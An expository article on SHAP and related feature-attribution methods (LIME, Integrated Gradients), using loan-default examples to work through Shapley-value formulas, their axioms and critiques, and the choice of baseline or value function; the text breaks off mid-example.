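# Post-hoc feature attribution with SHAP and related methods: what it explains in classifiers and in generative models

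## Classifiers, generative models and the idea of explaining a prediction

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a particular input. The user picks a single output of a trained model, such as the probability it gives to a diagnosis, and the method divides the credit for that number among the input's features, which may be columns of a table, pixels of an image or words of a text. The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework and software package that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Researchers built these methods mostly for classifiers, which are models that sort things into fixed categories. People now want to explain models that write text in the same way, but it is much harder to say what "the output" of such a model is.

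### Two kinds of model

A classifier has a fixed form of input and a fixed set of labels. For example, a lender that wants to predict which applicants will default, or fail to repay, collects records of past loans. Each record has the same columns, such as income, late payments and postcode, and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels. This is called supervised learning because the labels supply the right answers. The trained model turns any new row of values into one score per label. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, similarly define a classifier as a mapping from feature values to a number between 0 and 1 for each label.

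To test the model, the lender keeps some labelled loans out of training and counts how many the model gets right. This test can miss a model's reliance on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but should not affect the decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a well-known example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the held-out messages. An explanation of one prediction showed that the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection, so relying on headers did not lower the classifier's test accuracy. Postcode may well be a spurious feature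 in the loan model.

An autoregressive language model, the kind behind most chatbots, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then chooses one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The tokens already written, called the generated prefix, thus become input for every later step. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that this complicates attribution, because a classifier has one output to explain, while each generated token is both an output and an input.

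Suppose the lender gives a language model an applicant's file and asks for a written assessment, which begins "This applicant is a high risk". Once the model has written "high", the word "risk" is likely whatever the file contains. Explaining why "risk" came next is therefore different from explaining what in the file led to the bad assessment, and a longer text contains many more things one could try to explain.

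Whether a model is a classifier or a generative model depends more on how it is used than on how it is built. If the lender asks the same language model for a one-word answer, yes or no, and reads off the probability of "yes", the lender is using it as a text classifier.

### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

Attribution divides a single number, the explained quantity, which the user has to choose. There are three obvious candidates for both kinds of model.

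The logit is the raw score the model computes for a label or token. It can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: raise *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide by the sum, so that the results add up to 1. For a label *c* with logit *z*,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Say the loan model gives "repay" a logit of 2.0 and "default" a logit of 0.6. Then *e* to the 2.0 is 7.39, *e* to the 0.6 is 1.82, and the probability of default is 1.82 / 9.21, or about 0.20. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of that, −1.62. Now raise the default logit one unit at a time and leave the other alone:

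| Logit for "default" | Probability of default | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | −1.62 |
| 1.6 | 0.40 | −0.91 |
| 2.6 | 0.65 | −0.44 |
| 3.6 | 0.83 | −0.18 |

All three columns rise together, but at different rates. The first one-unit increase in the logit adds about 0.7 to the log-probability, and the last adds about 0.25. A feature's share of the credit can therefore depend on which column the user explains. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability of a class, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, explains the logit.

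For generated text the log-probability has a practical advantage. The probability of a whole text, given a prompt, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. With *q* for the probability of a single token and *n* tokens in all:

$$P(\text{text}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and the four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the probability of the whole sentence is their product, about 0.62. This product shrinks quickly in longer texts, and for a hundred tokens at 0.9 each it is less than 0.00003. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, here −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.11 − 0.05 = −0.49, which is easier to handle and to split up token by token.

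### What an attribution is, and what it resembles

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers giving each feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black image. They argue that a baseline is needed because people who blame something on a cause implicitly compare it with a case where the cause was absent.

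For the loan model the baseline might be a set of past applicants with an average predicted default risk of 12%. The applicant at hand gets 20%. An attribution could then read: late payments +6 points, postcode +5, income −3. The scores add up to the 8 points that separate this applicant from the average, a property called completeness. (The numbers are invented, but SHAP output looks much like this.)

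Such an attribution is post-hoc because it is computed after training, on a model that was not built to produce explanations. It is also local because it concerns one output for one applicant.

A global importance ranking describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a short forerunner of the SHAP paper, explain why the local question is easier to answer. A linear model can be summarised briefly because the same coefficients hold for every case, and although a complex model has no such summary, its behaviour around a single case may still be simple enough to describe. Local scores can also be combined into a global picture. Lundberg and Lee stacked many of them for a model of 2,000 decision trees that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, and found that marital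 status was the strongest predictor. They took this as a sign that many people had reported a joint income. A global ranking is not a safe guide to individual cases, however. Postcode could top the lender's global ranking and still have almost no effect on the prediction for an applicant from an unremarkable area.

Some models need no separate explainer. In a decision tree, one can follow the branches from the root to the answer. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as independent given the label, applied to a passenger on the *Titanic*. The overall survival rate was 32%, and the model predicted a 67% chance of survival for this passenger. Taking the logarithm of the model's equation splits the prediction into a contribution from each feature. Being female raised the predicted chance, travelling third class lowered it,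 and being an adult lowered it slightly. Sarpong and Commey reserve the word "interpretability" for cases like this, where a person can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure alone. Similarly, a lender with a points-based scorecard can read the weight on postcode directly, and that weight applies to all applicants. A post-hoc attribution is a separate account of the model, so it can be wrong about the model.

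Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the result, such as "with an income $4,000 higher, the model would have approved you." This difference matters in American lending. According to *Keeping Fintech Fair*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, lenders must tell rejected applicants the top factors behind the decision, and the notices are supposed to help people improve their credit standing. A ranked list of scores seems a natural way to report the top factors. It is far less clear whether the list helps applicants improve their credit standing, because a large score does not show how much the factor would have to change, or whether changing it would help.

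### Postcode and default

People most often confuse attribution with a causal claim about the world. A postcode doesn't cause anyone to miss a payment, but it predicts default because it correlates with other things, such as local wages, family wealth and the after-effects of redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting* (2024) mentions earlier findings that borrowers who browsed in incognito mode or used an anonymous email address were more likely to default, and warns that this newer kind of lending data can act as an illegal proxy for race or gender.

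A model trained to predict will use any of this if it helps. Suppose that postcode then gets +5 points. The score can be correct even though postcodes don't cause defaults, because it describes how the model used postcode. It doesn't show that borrowers would become better risks by moving house.

Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues show in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, that SHAP values can be badly misleading when read as causal effects. They simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true causes of renewal. They then trained a model to predict renewal and computed SHAP values. Customers who reported more bugs got higher scores for renewal, although in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one made it less likely. The association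 came from how much customers needed the product, which was not among the model's inputs. Customers who need the product more use it heavily, encounter more bugs, report them, and renew. Discounts had a small positive effect on renewal but a negative association with it in the model, because salespeople gave the largest discounts to customers who were already less likely to renew.

One feature, the state of the regional economy, had SHAP values close to its true effect because it varied independently of everything else in the simulation, measured or not. So a score can match a causal effect under the right conditions. But Dillon and colleagues could check those conditions only because they had written the simulation, and a lender with a table of past loans can't do the same. Postcode, for example, is far from independent because it is closely tied to income, wealth and history.

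### A short history

The mathematics comes from economics, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group of people earn together. The rule became a central concept of cooperative game theory, according to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes each person's value as the amount they can expect to add when they join a group that forms in random order. One of its examples is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If one person has a left glove and two others have a right glove each, the first person's value is about 67 cents and the others' is about 17 cents each.

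Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to individual predictions of any classifier, with feature values in place of people. The general-purpose methods that they knew of masked one feature at a time and measured how the prediction changed. This fails for the expression "1 OR 1", because masking either value leaves the answer at 1 and so both seem irrelevant. Their own method looks at every subset of the features. The chance of a 1 is three quarters when both values are unknown and certain when both are known, so each value gets half of the difference, or one eighth. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so they estimated the result from random samples.

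In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced another method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which doesn't require access to the inside of the classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, with some words deleted or some patches of the image greyed out, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as scores for the words or patches.

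Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs access to the model's gradients. For each feature, it adds up how steeply the output responds along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The formula matches a method for sharing costs that Shapley and Robert Aumann published in 1974. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, also in 2017. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one additive form, and proved that Shapley values are the only scores of that form with three properties they considered desirable.

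Axioms alone do not settle which scores to use. Sundararajan and colleagues compare their method, Integrated Gradients, with Shapley's on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If the numbers are one left glove and three right gloves, the function returns the number of pairs they make. Starting from no gloves, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for the single pair to the left glove, the scarce item, while Shapley's rule splits the credit equally between left and right. Both answers follow from reasonable axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a score is meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind it.

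Researchers later extended Shapley values to language models, where the theory is less settled. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) adapts them and identifies two obstacles. The theory assumes that the same input always gives the same output, which is not true when tokens are sampled randomly, and the method requires many runs of a computationally demanding model. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports that there is no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. *Shapley in Context* (2026), however, finds that Shapley values computed against a baseline satisfy a set of axioms drawn from financial practice when language models make predictions from text. This finding conflicts less with the earlier doubts than it seems to, because the model's output in the financial setting is a single number measuring risk, so the language model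 is used as a classifier would be. The doubts concern open-ended text, where Nguyen argues that scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified what they explain.

A loan officer at the lender sees the line "postcode: +5 points" and has to decide what she can conclude from it. She might want to know whether the model would have scored the same person differently at another address, whether it discriminates, or what to write in the rejection letter. If a language model wrote the assessment, she might also want to know whether the postcode affected the verdict or only a phrase in the second paragraph.

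## The Shapley value as a measure of a feature's contribution

SHAP applies Shapley's rule to the features of a model. Each feature's score is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, with the features added in random order. The loan officer's "postcode: +5 points" therefore means that adding the postcode raises the prediction by 5 points on average.

### The formula

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. For a model with *n* features, it has the form

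$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z'_i$$

Each *z'ᵢ* equals 1 when feature *i* is present and 0 when it is absent. *φᵢ* is the score of feature *i*, and *φ₀* is the output when every feature is absent. In this small model, adding a feature always changes the output by the same amount. In real models, the effect of one feature usually depends on the others, so the method needs a rule for combining a feature's many different effects into one score.

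Shapley's rule begins with a value function *v*, which gives the model's output *v(S)* when only the features in the set *S* are present. (Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to choose something to put in their place, and the choice affects *v*.) The score of feature *i* is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

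*N* is the set of all features, and the sum covers every subset *S* that doesn't contain *i*, including the empty one. The square brackets hold the marginal contribution of *i*, which is the change in the output when *i* joins the features in *S*. The fraction in front is the weight on that contribution. In the fraction, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and the exclamation marks are factorials. For example, 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, the number of orders in which three features can arrive, and 0! is 1. The weight equals the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* arrive before *i*.

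### A worked example

Suppose a model estimates the risk of default from an applicant's debt (D), missed payments (M) and years in the current job (Y). For one applicant, the value function is:

| Features present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| D | 0.20 |
| M | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.10 |
| D and M | 0.60 |
| D and Y | 0.20 |
| M and Y | 0.40 |
| D, M and Y | 0.70 |

The three features can arrive in six orders. In the order D, M, Y, the risk goes from 0.10 to 0.20, then to 0.60, then to 0.70, so debt adds 0.10, missed payments 0.40 and years in the job 0.10. The other orders give different amounts:

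| Order of arrival | Added by D | Added by M | Added by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, Y | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| D, Y, M | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| M, D, Y | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| M, Y, D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Y, D, M | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Y, M, D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.20** | **0.35** | **0.05** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.60, the difference between the prediction of 0.70 and the starting value of 0.10.

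The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Debt comes first in 1/3 of them, second after M in 1/6, second after Y in 1/6, and last in 1/3, so its score is (1/3 × 0.10) + (1/6 × 0.30) + (1/6 × 0.10) + (1/3 × 0.30) = 0.20.

### How joint effects disappear

Debt alone adds 0.10 to the risk and missed payments alone add 0.20, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.20 is their joint effect, or interaction. Missed payments and years in the job also have a joint effect, of 0.10. Debt and years in the job have none, and no joint effect requires all three features.

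Shapley's rule divides every joint effect equally among the features involved, as Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) explain in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. Debt gets its own effect of 0.10 plus half of its 0.20 joint effect with missed payments. Missed payments get their own 0.20, plus 0.10 from the joint effect with debt and 0.05 from the one with years in the job. Years in the job have no effect alone, so their score of 0.05 comes entirely from their half of the joint effect with missed payments.

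The scores no longer show any of this. Suppose a second model starts at 0.10 and adds 0.20 for this debt, 0.35 for these missed payments and 0.05 for the years in the job. It makes the same prediction and gets the same scores, but without the debt, the first model would predict 0.40 and the second 0.50. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that nobody can tell from the Shapley values of a single prediction whether a model adds up separate effects or relies on complicated combinations. A feature can even score zero while taking part in several joint effects, if these cancel out.

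In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the extreme case of a model that multiplies together independent inputs, each with an average of zero. If any input is absent, the expected output is zero, so the whole prediction is a joint effect and every input gets an equal share. With two inputs of 100 and 0.1, the output is 10 and each input scores 5.

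Bordt and von Luxburg address this by also scoring groups of features, up to a size the user chooses. With groups of two, the loan explanation would list debt 0.10, missed payments 0.20, debt and missed payments together 0.20, and missed payments and years in the job together 0.10. This is more informative, but the list grows quickly. Ten features form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups in all. Bordt and von Luxburg also found that a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features at once.

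### The three properties and the uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by listing three properties that they think scores should have.

*Local accuracy*, another name for completeness, means that the starting value plus the scores equals the model's prediction. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the input being explained scores zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every set of other features rises or stays the same, that feature's score must not fall. For example, if the lender retrains its model and missed payments now add more to the risk in every combination, their score can't go down.

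According to their theorem, Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. They concluded that methods that give other scores, including LIME, must violate local accuracy or consistency.

However, the theorem is wrong as stated. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a counterexample, a method that adds the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. In the loan example, the order D, M, Y gives 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10. These scores add up correctly, and the method also satisfies missingness and consistency. But it violates symmetry, the requirement that two features score the same if they make the same contribution to every set of other features. Lundberg and Lee had argued that consistency implies symmetry. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) proves that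 it doesn't, using two interchangeable features that add 1 each alone and 3 together. A fixed order gives 1 to the feature added first and 2 to the other. Van Batenburg also proves that the Shapley value is the only solution once symmetry is added and some definitions are tightened. Few people would object to adding symmetry, since it only requires treating interchangeable features alike.

Shapley's original 1953 theorem uses four axioms. Two are symmetry and efficiency, which is the same as completeness. Under the dummy axiom, a player who never changes the result gets zero. Under additivity, if one game is the sum of two others, each player's score in it is the sum of their scores in the other two. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which the loan example illustrates. In one simple game, debt and missed payments together produce 0.20 and either alone produces nothing. Years in the job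 gets zero by the dummy axiom, and the other two get 0.10 each by symmetry and efficiency. The loan example is the sum of four such games, one for each separate or joint effect, so by additivity the scores must be 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05. The same argument works for any value function.

Researchers usually call the property linearity when it involves adding models instead of games. A random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so under a linear method each feature's score for the forest is the average of its scores for the trees. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

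The theorem guarantees a unique set of scores only for a fixed value function, *v*. Lundberg and Lee state this condition, but people who cite the result often omit it. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores one half. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the second input scores 1 and the first scores 0, because only the second differs from the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" in practice because there are so many ways of defining *v* in the literature, and they give such different scores. That is too strong, since the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing a given *v*, but it gives the lender no basis for choosing *v*.

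A feature's Shapley value also depends on which form of the model's output is explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, explained the same model's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and its final yes-or-no decision, and found that the most important feature and even the signs of the scores could differ. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that if a model has several outputs, such as one for each possible diagnosis, the axioms require a separate set of scores for each. Any method that scores the features for all outputs jointly must therefore give up at least one axiom.

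### Linear models

For a linear model, the average over all orders reduces to a short formula. Write the model as

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j$$

where *b* is a constant and *wⱼ* is the weight on feature *j*. Suppose that the features are independent, so that the expected value of an absent feature is its overall average, E[*xⱼ*], whatever the present features are. Then

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j E[x_j]$$

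When feature *j* joins, *wⱼ*E[*xⱼ*] becomes *wⱼxⱼ* and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is the same for every *S*, so the average is too:

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j])$$

If each missed payment adds 4 points to the predicted risk, the average applicant has missed 0.5 payments and this one has missed 2, the score is 4 × 1.5 = +6 points. An applicant with no missed payments scores −2. A score thus combines the weight of a feature with how unusual its value is, and a feature at its average value scores zero however large its weight. The starting value *φ₀* is the prediction for an average applicant, *b* plus the sum of the *wⱼ*E[*xⱼ*]. (Lundberg and Lee's paper gives it as *b* alone, which is correct only if that sum is zero.)

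Something similar holds for generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature. The curve for debt, for instance, may level off above some threshold. As long as the features don't interact, each feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value, up to a constant. When Bordt and von Luxburg trained such a model and ran SHAP on it, the scores lay almost exactly on the model's curves. Shapley values are easiest to interpret for these models, which people can also interpret without them.

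### What LIME and Integrated Gradients measure instead

LIME gets its scores by fitting a line. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-\mathrm{dist}(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *x* is the original input, each *z* is an altered copy of it, and *z'* lists which features the copy keeps. The squared term measures how far the simple model's output is from the real model's. The weight *πₓ(z)* shrinks as the copy gets less like the original, and *σ* controls how fast. The last term, *Ω(g)*, penalises complicated explanations and in practice limits how many features can get a score.

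The width *σ* has no counterpart in the Shapley formula. Suppose we fit LIME's line to the eight combinations in the loan example without limiting the number of features. If *σ* is very small, almost only the complete file and the three files with one feature missing affect the fit. Each feature's score is then the drop in predicted risk when that feature is removed from the complete file: 0.30 for debt, 0.50 for missed payments and 0.10 for years in the job. These scores add up to 0.90 instead of 0.60 because each joint effect counts in full for both features. If *σ* is so large that all eight combinations count equally, the scores happen to match the Shapley values in this example, but the fitted line predicts a risk of 0.625 for the applicant instead of 0.70.

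LIME therefore measures how the model behaves near the input, at a scale the user can set. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that, contrary to popular belief, the Shapley values used in SHAP don't describe this local behaviour. Two thirds of the loan model's marginal contributions come from files with at most one feature already present, which hardly resemble the applicant's. The two methods are still closely related, because Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values exactly. Their estimation method, Kernel SHAP, is based on this result.

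Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a line has limits. Even near the input, the model may be too curved for any line to fit, which the user can check by measuring the fit on the altered copies. The chosen features may also be unable to express the reason for the model's output, a problem that affects SHAP equally. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no patch of the image is responsible, and switching patches on and off won't reveal the rule.

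Integrated Gradients uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. For an input *x* and a baseline *x'*, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature *i* as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together from their baseline values to their actual ones. The integral averages a feature's gradient along this path, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value. Averaging is necessary because the gradient at the input can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* has raised the output, and Integrated Gradients gives *x* a score of 1.

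Shapley's rule moves each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in a single jump, so it never uses the values in between. Sundararajan and Najmi compare it with Integrated Gradients using the function (*x₁* + *x₂*)³, a baseline of zero and the input (5, 1). Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while Shapley's rule gives 170 and 46. They also explain that if you cut each feature into many small steps and apply Shapley's rule with each step as a separate player, each feature's total approaches its Integrated Gradients score as the steps get smaller.

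For a photograph with an all-black baseline, Integrated Gradients runs the model on dimmed versions of the whole picture and measures how the output responds as the picture brightens. Shapley's rule instead runs the model on images that mix original and black pixels. Integrated Gradients doesn't work for decision trees, because their output changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that Integrated Gradients and the single-baseline version of Shapley's rule share a set of axioms, and that each is the only method that satisfies those axioms plus one more that sounds sensible. For Integrated Gradients, the additional axiom is proportionality, which requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values. For the single-baseline Shapley rule, it is demand monotonicity, which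 requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers the feature's score.

### Why a fair division?

Shapley was looking for a fair way to divide money. Fairness doesn't apply to dividing a prediction among features, so using his rule to explain predictions needs a different justification.

Defenders of the Shapley value can point out that its scores add up, which guards against counting the same effect twice or leaving part of the prediction unexplained. Symmetry keeps column order from affecting the result. Sundararajan and colleagues had another reason for relying on axioms. They found that when an explanation looks wrong, experiments can't easily show whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

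Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the results match people's intuitions. They asked 30 people to explain a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise. For the patient with both, Shapley's rule gives each symptom 1. Another 52 people divided a $5 prize, determined by the best individual result, among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly. Shapley's rule gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. The most common human answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. Because the participants had to assign credit, the study shows how people divide an output when asked to, but not whether they would choose to explain it that way.

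Kumar and colleagues object especially to the additivity axiom because adding two games together has no obvious meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook's description of it as "mathematically convenient". But without additivity, the other axioms don't determine a unique set of scores. A method could satisfy them by giving zero to irrelevant features and the same score to all the rest, so debt, missed payments and years in the job would each get 0.20. Or it could divide the joint effect of debt and missed payments in proportion to their separate effects, giving two thirds to missed payments. Additivity rules this out because it requires the joint effect to be divided as if it were the only effect in the model. Nothing in the model determines whether an equal split or a two-to-one split is correct.

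Lundberg and Lee's version partly avoids this objection because it replaces additivity with consistency, which is easier to defend. Suppose the second loan model, which adds its effects, is changed to add only 0.05 for debt instead of 0.20. If every feature received an equal score, each score would fall from 0.20 to 0.15, even the one for missed payments, whose effect hasn't changed. Most people would consider that a flaw, and consistency rules it out. Still, consistency and additivity both restrict how scores may vary from one model to another, and one could not discover either by examining a single model.

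Other critics would keep additivity and give up completeness. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that forcing scores to add up may distort them when features are correlated or interact. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that for a smooth and nearly linear model, any stable method that is complete and linear and gives zero to irrelevant features must produce scores close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline. They consider this too restrictive and keep only linearity. One of their alternatives scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature is fixed and the others vary over their whole range, and these scores needn't add up to the prediction.

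In a game, any group of players can form, but *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some sets of features shouldn't count when assigning importance. According to the paper, counting them is one reason why a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero, or an irrelevant feature a non-zero value.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people explain an outcome by dividing it among its causes. Research in the social sciences suggests that people explain why one thing happened instead of another, and that they select a few causes. A Shapley explanation does make a comparison, because it explains why the risk is 0.70 instead of the average, although the average prediction may not match any real applicant. But it doesn't select a few causes. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations.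 Even when people know which mutation a beetle has, they prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. For a beetle with one mutation, Shapley's rule would give half the credit to the temperature and half to the mutation. Similarly, a colleague of the loan officer might say that the applicant is risky because of the combination of heavy debt and missed payments, but the scores 0.20 and 0.35 can't represent that reason.

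## What it means for a feature to be absent

The Shapley formula needs a prediction for every subset of the features, but most models can't run with values missing. One could train a separate model on every subset, as does an older method for linear models that Lundberg and Lee mention. With ten features this takes about a thousand models, and the scores then describe all of them, not just the one the lender uses. SHAP and most later methods keep the single trained model and replace the absent values with substitutes, and the choice of substitute determines what the scores mean. The same problem comes up when one greys out part of a photograph or removes words from a prompt.

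### Three value functions

Suppose the loan model uses age and years in the current job, and the applicant is 22. The formula requires a prediction with age present and years in the job absent.

The simplest option is a fixed baseline. Write *x* for the applicant's file, *x'* for the baseline file, *S* for the set of present features and *S̄* for the absent ones. Then

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

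If the baseline file lists six years in the job, the model predicts the risk for a 22-year-old with six years in the job. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a lender can choose the baseline to suit the person who gets the explanation. If the baseline has the applicant's age, age scores zero, and the credit goes only to things the applicant could change. But someone has to choose the baseline, and often no candidate is clearly best.

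The marginal value function avoids a single baseline by averaging over many:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here *X* is a randomly chosen past applicant. The software takes the number of years in the job from each past applicant's file, combines it with the age of 22, and averages the model's predictions. Some of the combinations are impossible, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

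The conditional value function takes the known values into account:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The software now averages the predictions only over past applicants who are 22, none of whom has been in a job for 25 years.

If age and years in the job were independent, the marginal and conditional versions would agree, because 22-year-olds would have the same distribution of years in the job as everyone else. When features are correlated, the two versions generally give different scores.

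In the marginal version, the software can take all the absent values from one past file or each value from a different file. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. The average output is 0.5 with whole files and 0.25 with mixed ones, so the choice changes even the total to be divided among the features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight variants in a study with fraud analysts.

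Papers also use the names inconsistently, so a method's formula is a safer guide than its name. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a different method, which fills in absent features according to the causal structure of the data.

### What SHAP defines and what it computes

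In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function, then offer two optional assumptions that simplify the calculation. If the features are independent, the marginal average can replace the conditional one. If the model is also linear, a single prediction with every absent feature set to its mean can replace the average, which amounts to using a fixed baseline.

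Kernel SHAP, the paper's general-purpose method, assumes that features are independent. As Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) explain in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, the method takes the absent values from rows of the training data, whether or not they fit the values that are present. It therefore computes marginal scores, although the definition is conditional. Kumar and colleagues compare the value function each method defines with the one it computes, and find the same mismatch in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method. The mismatch matters in practice because, as Aas and colleagues note, features in real data are very rarely independent.

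Tree SHAP, a fast version for decision trees, originally estimated the conditional average from the training rows that ended up in each branch of the tree. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that this implicitly assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". According to Aas and colleagues, the method captures only part of the dependence between features and can be very inaccurate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, report that the SHAP package later switched its tree explainer to the marginal version. Two analysts who both used SHAP may therefore have computed different quantities.

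### A feature the model never reads

Janzing and colleagues use a tiny example to show how much depends on the choice. The model is *f*(*x₁*, *x₂*) = *x₁*, so it ignores *x₂* completely. Both features are binary and always equal, and half of the inputs are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
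| *x₁* | 1 | 1 |
| *x₂* | 0.5 | 1 |
| *x₁* and *x₂* | 1 | 1 |

They differ only in the third row. In the marginal version, *x₁* is still 0 half the time when *x₂* is known to be 1, whereas in the conditional version *x₁* must then be 1 too.

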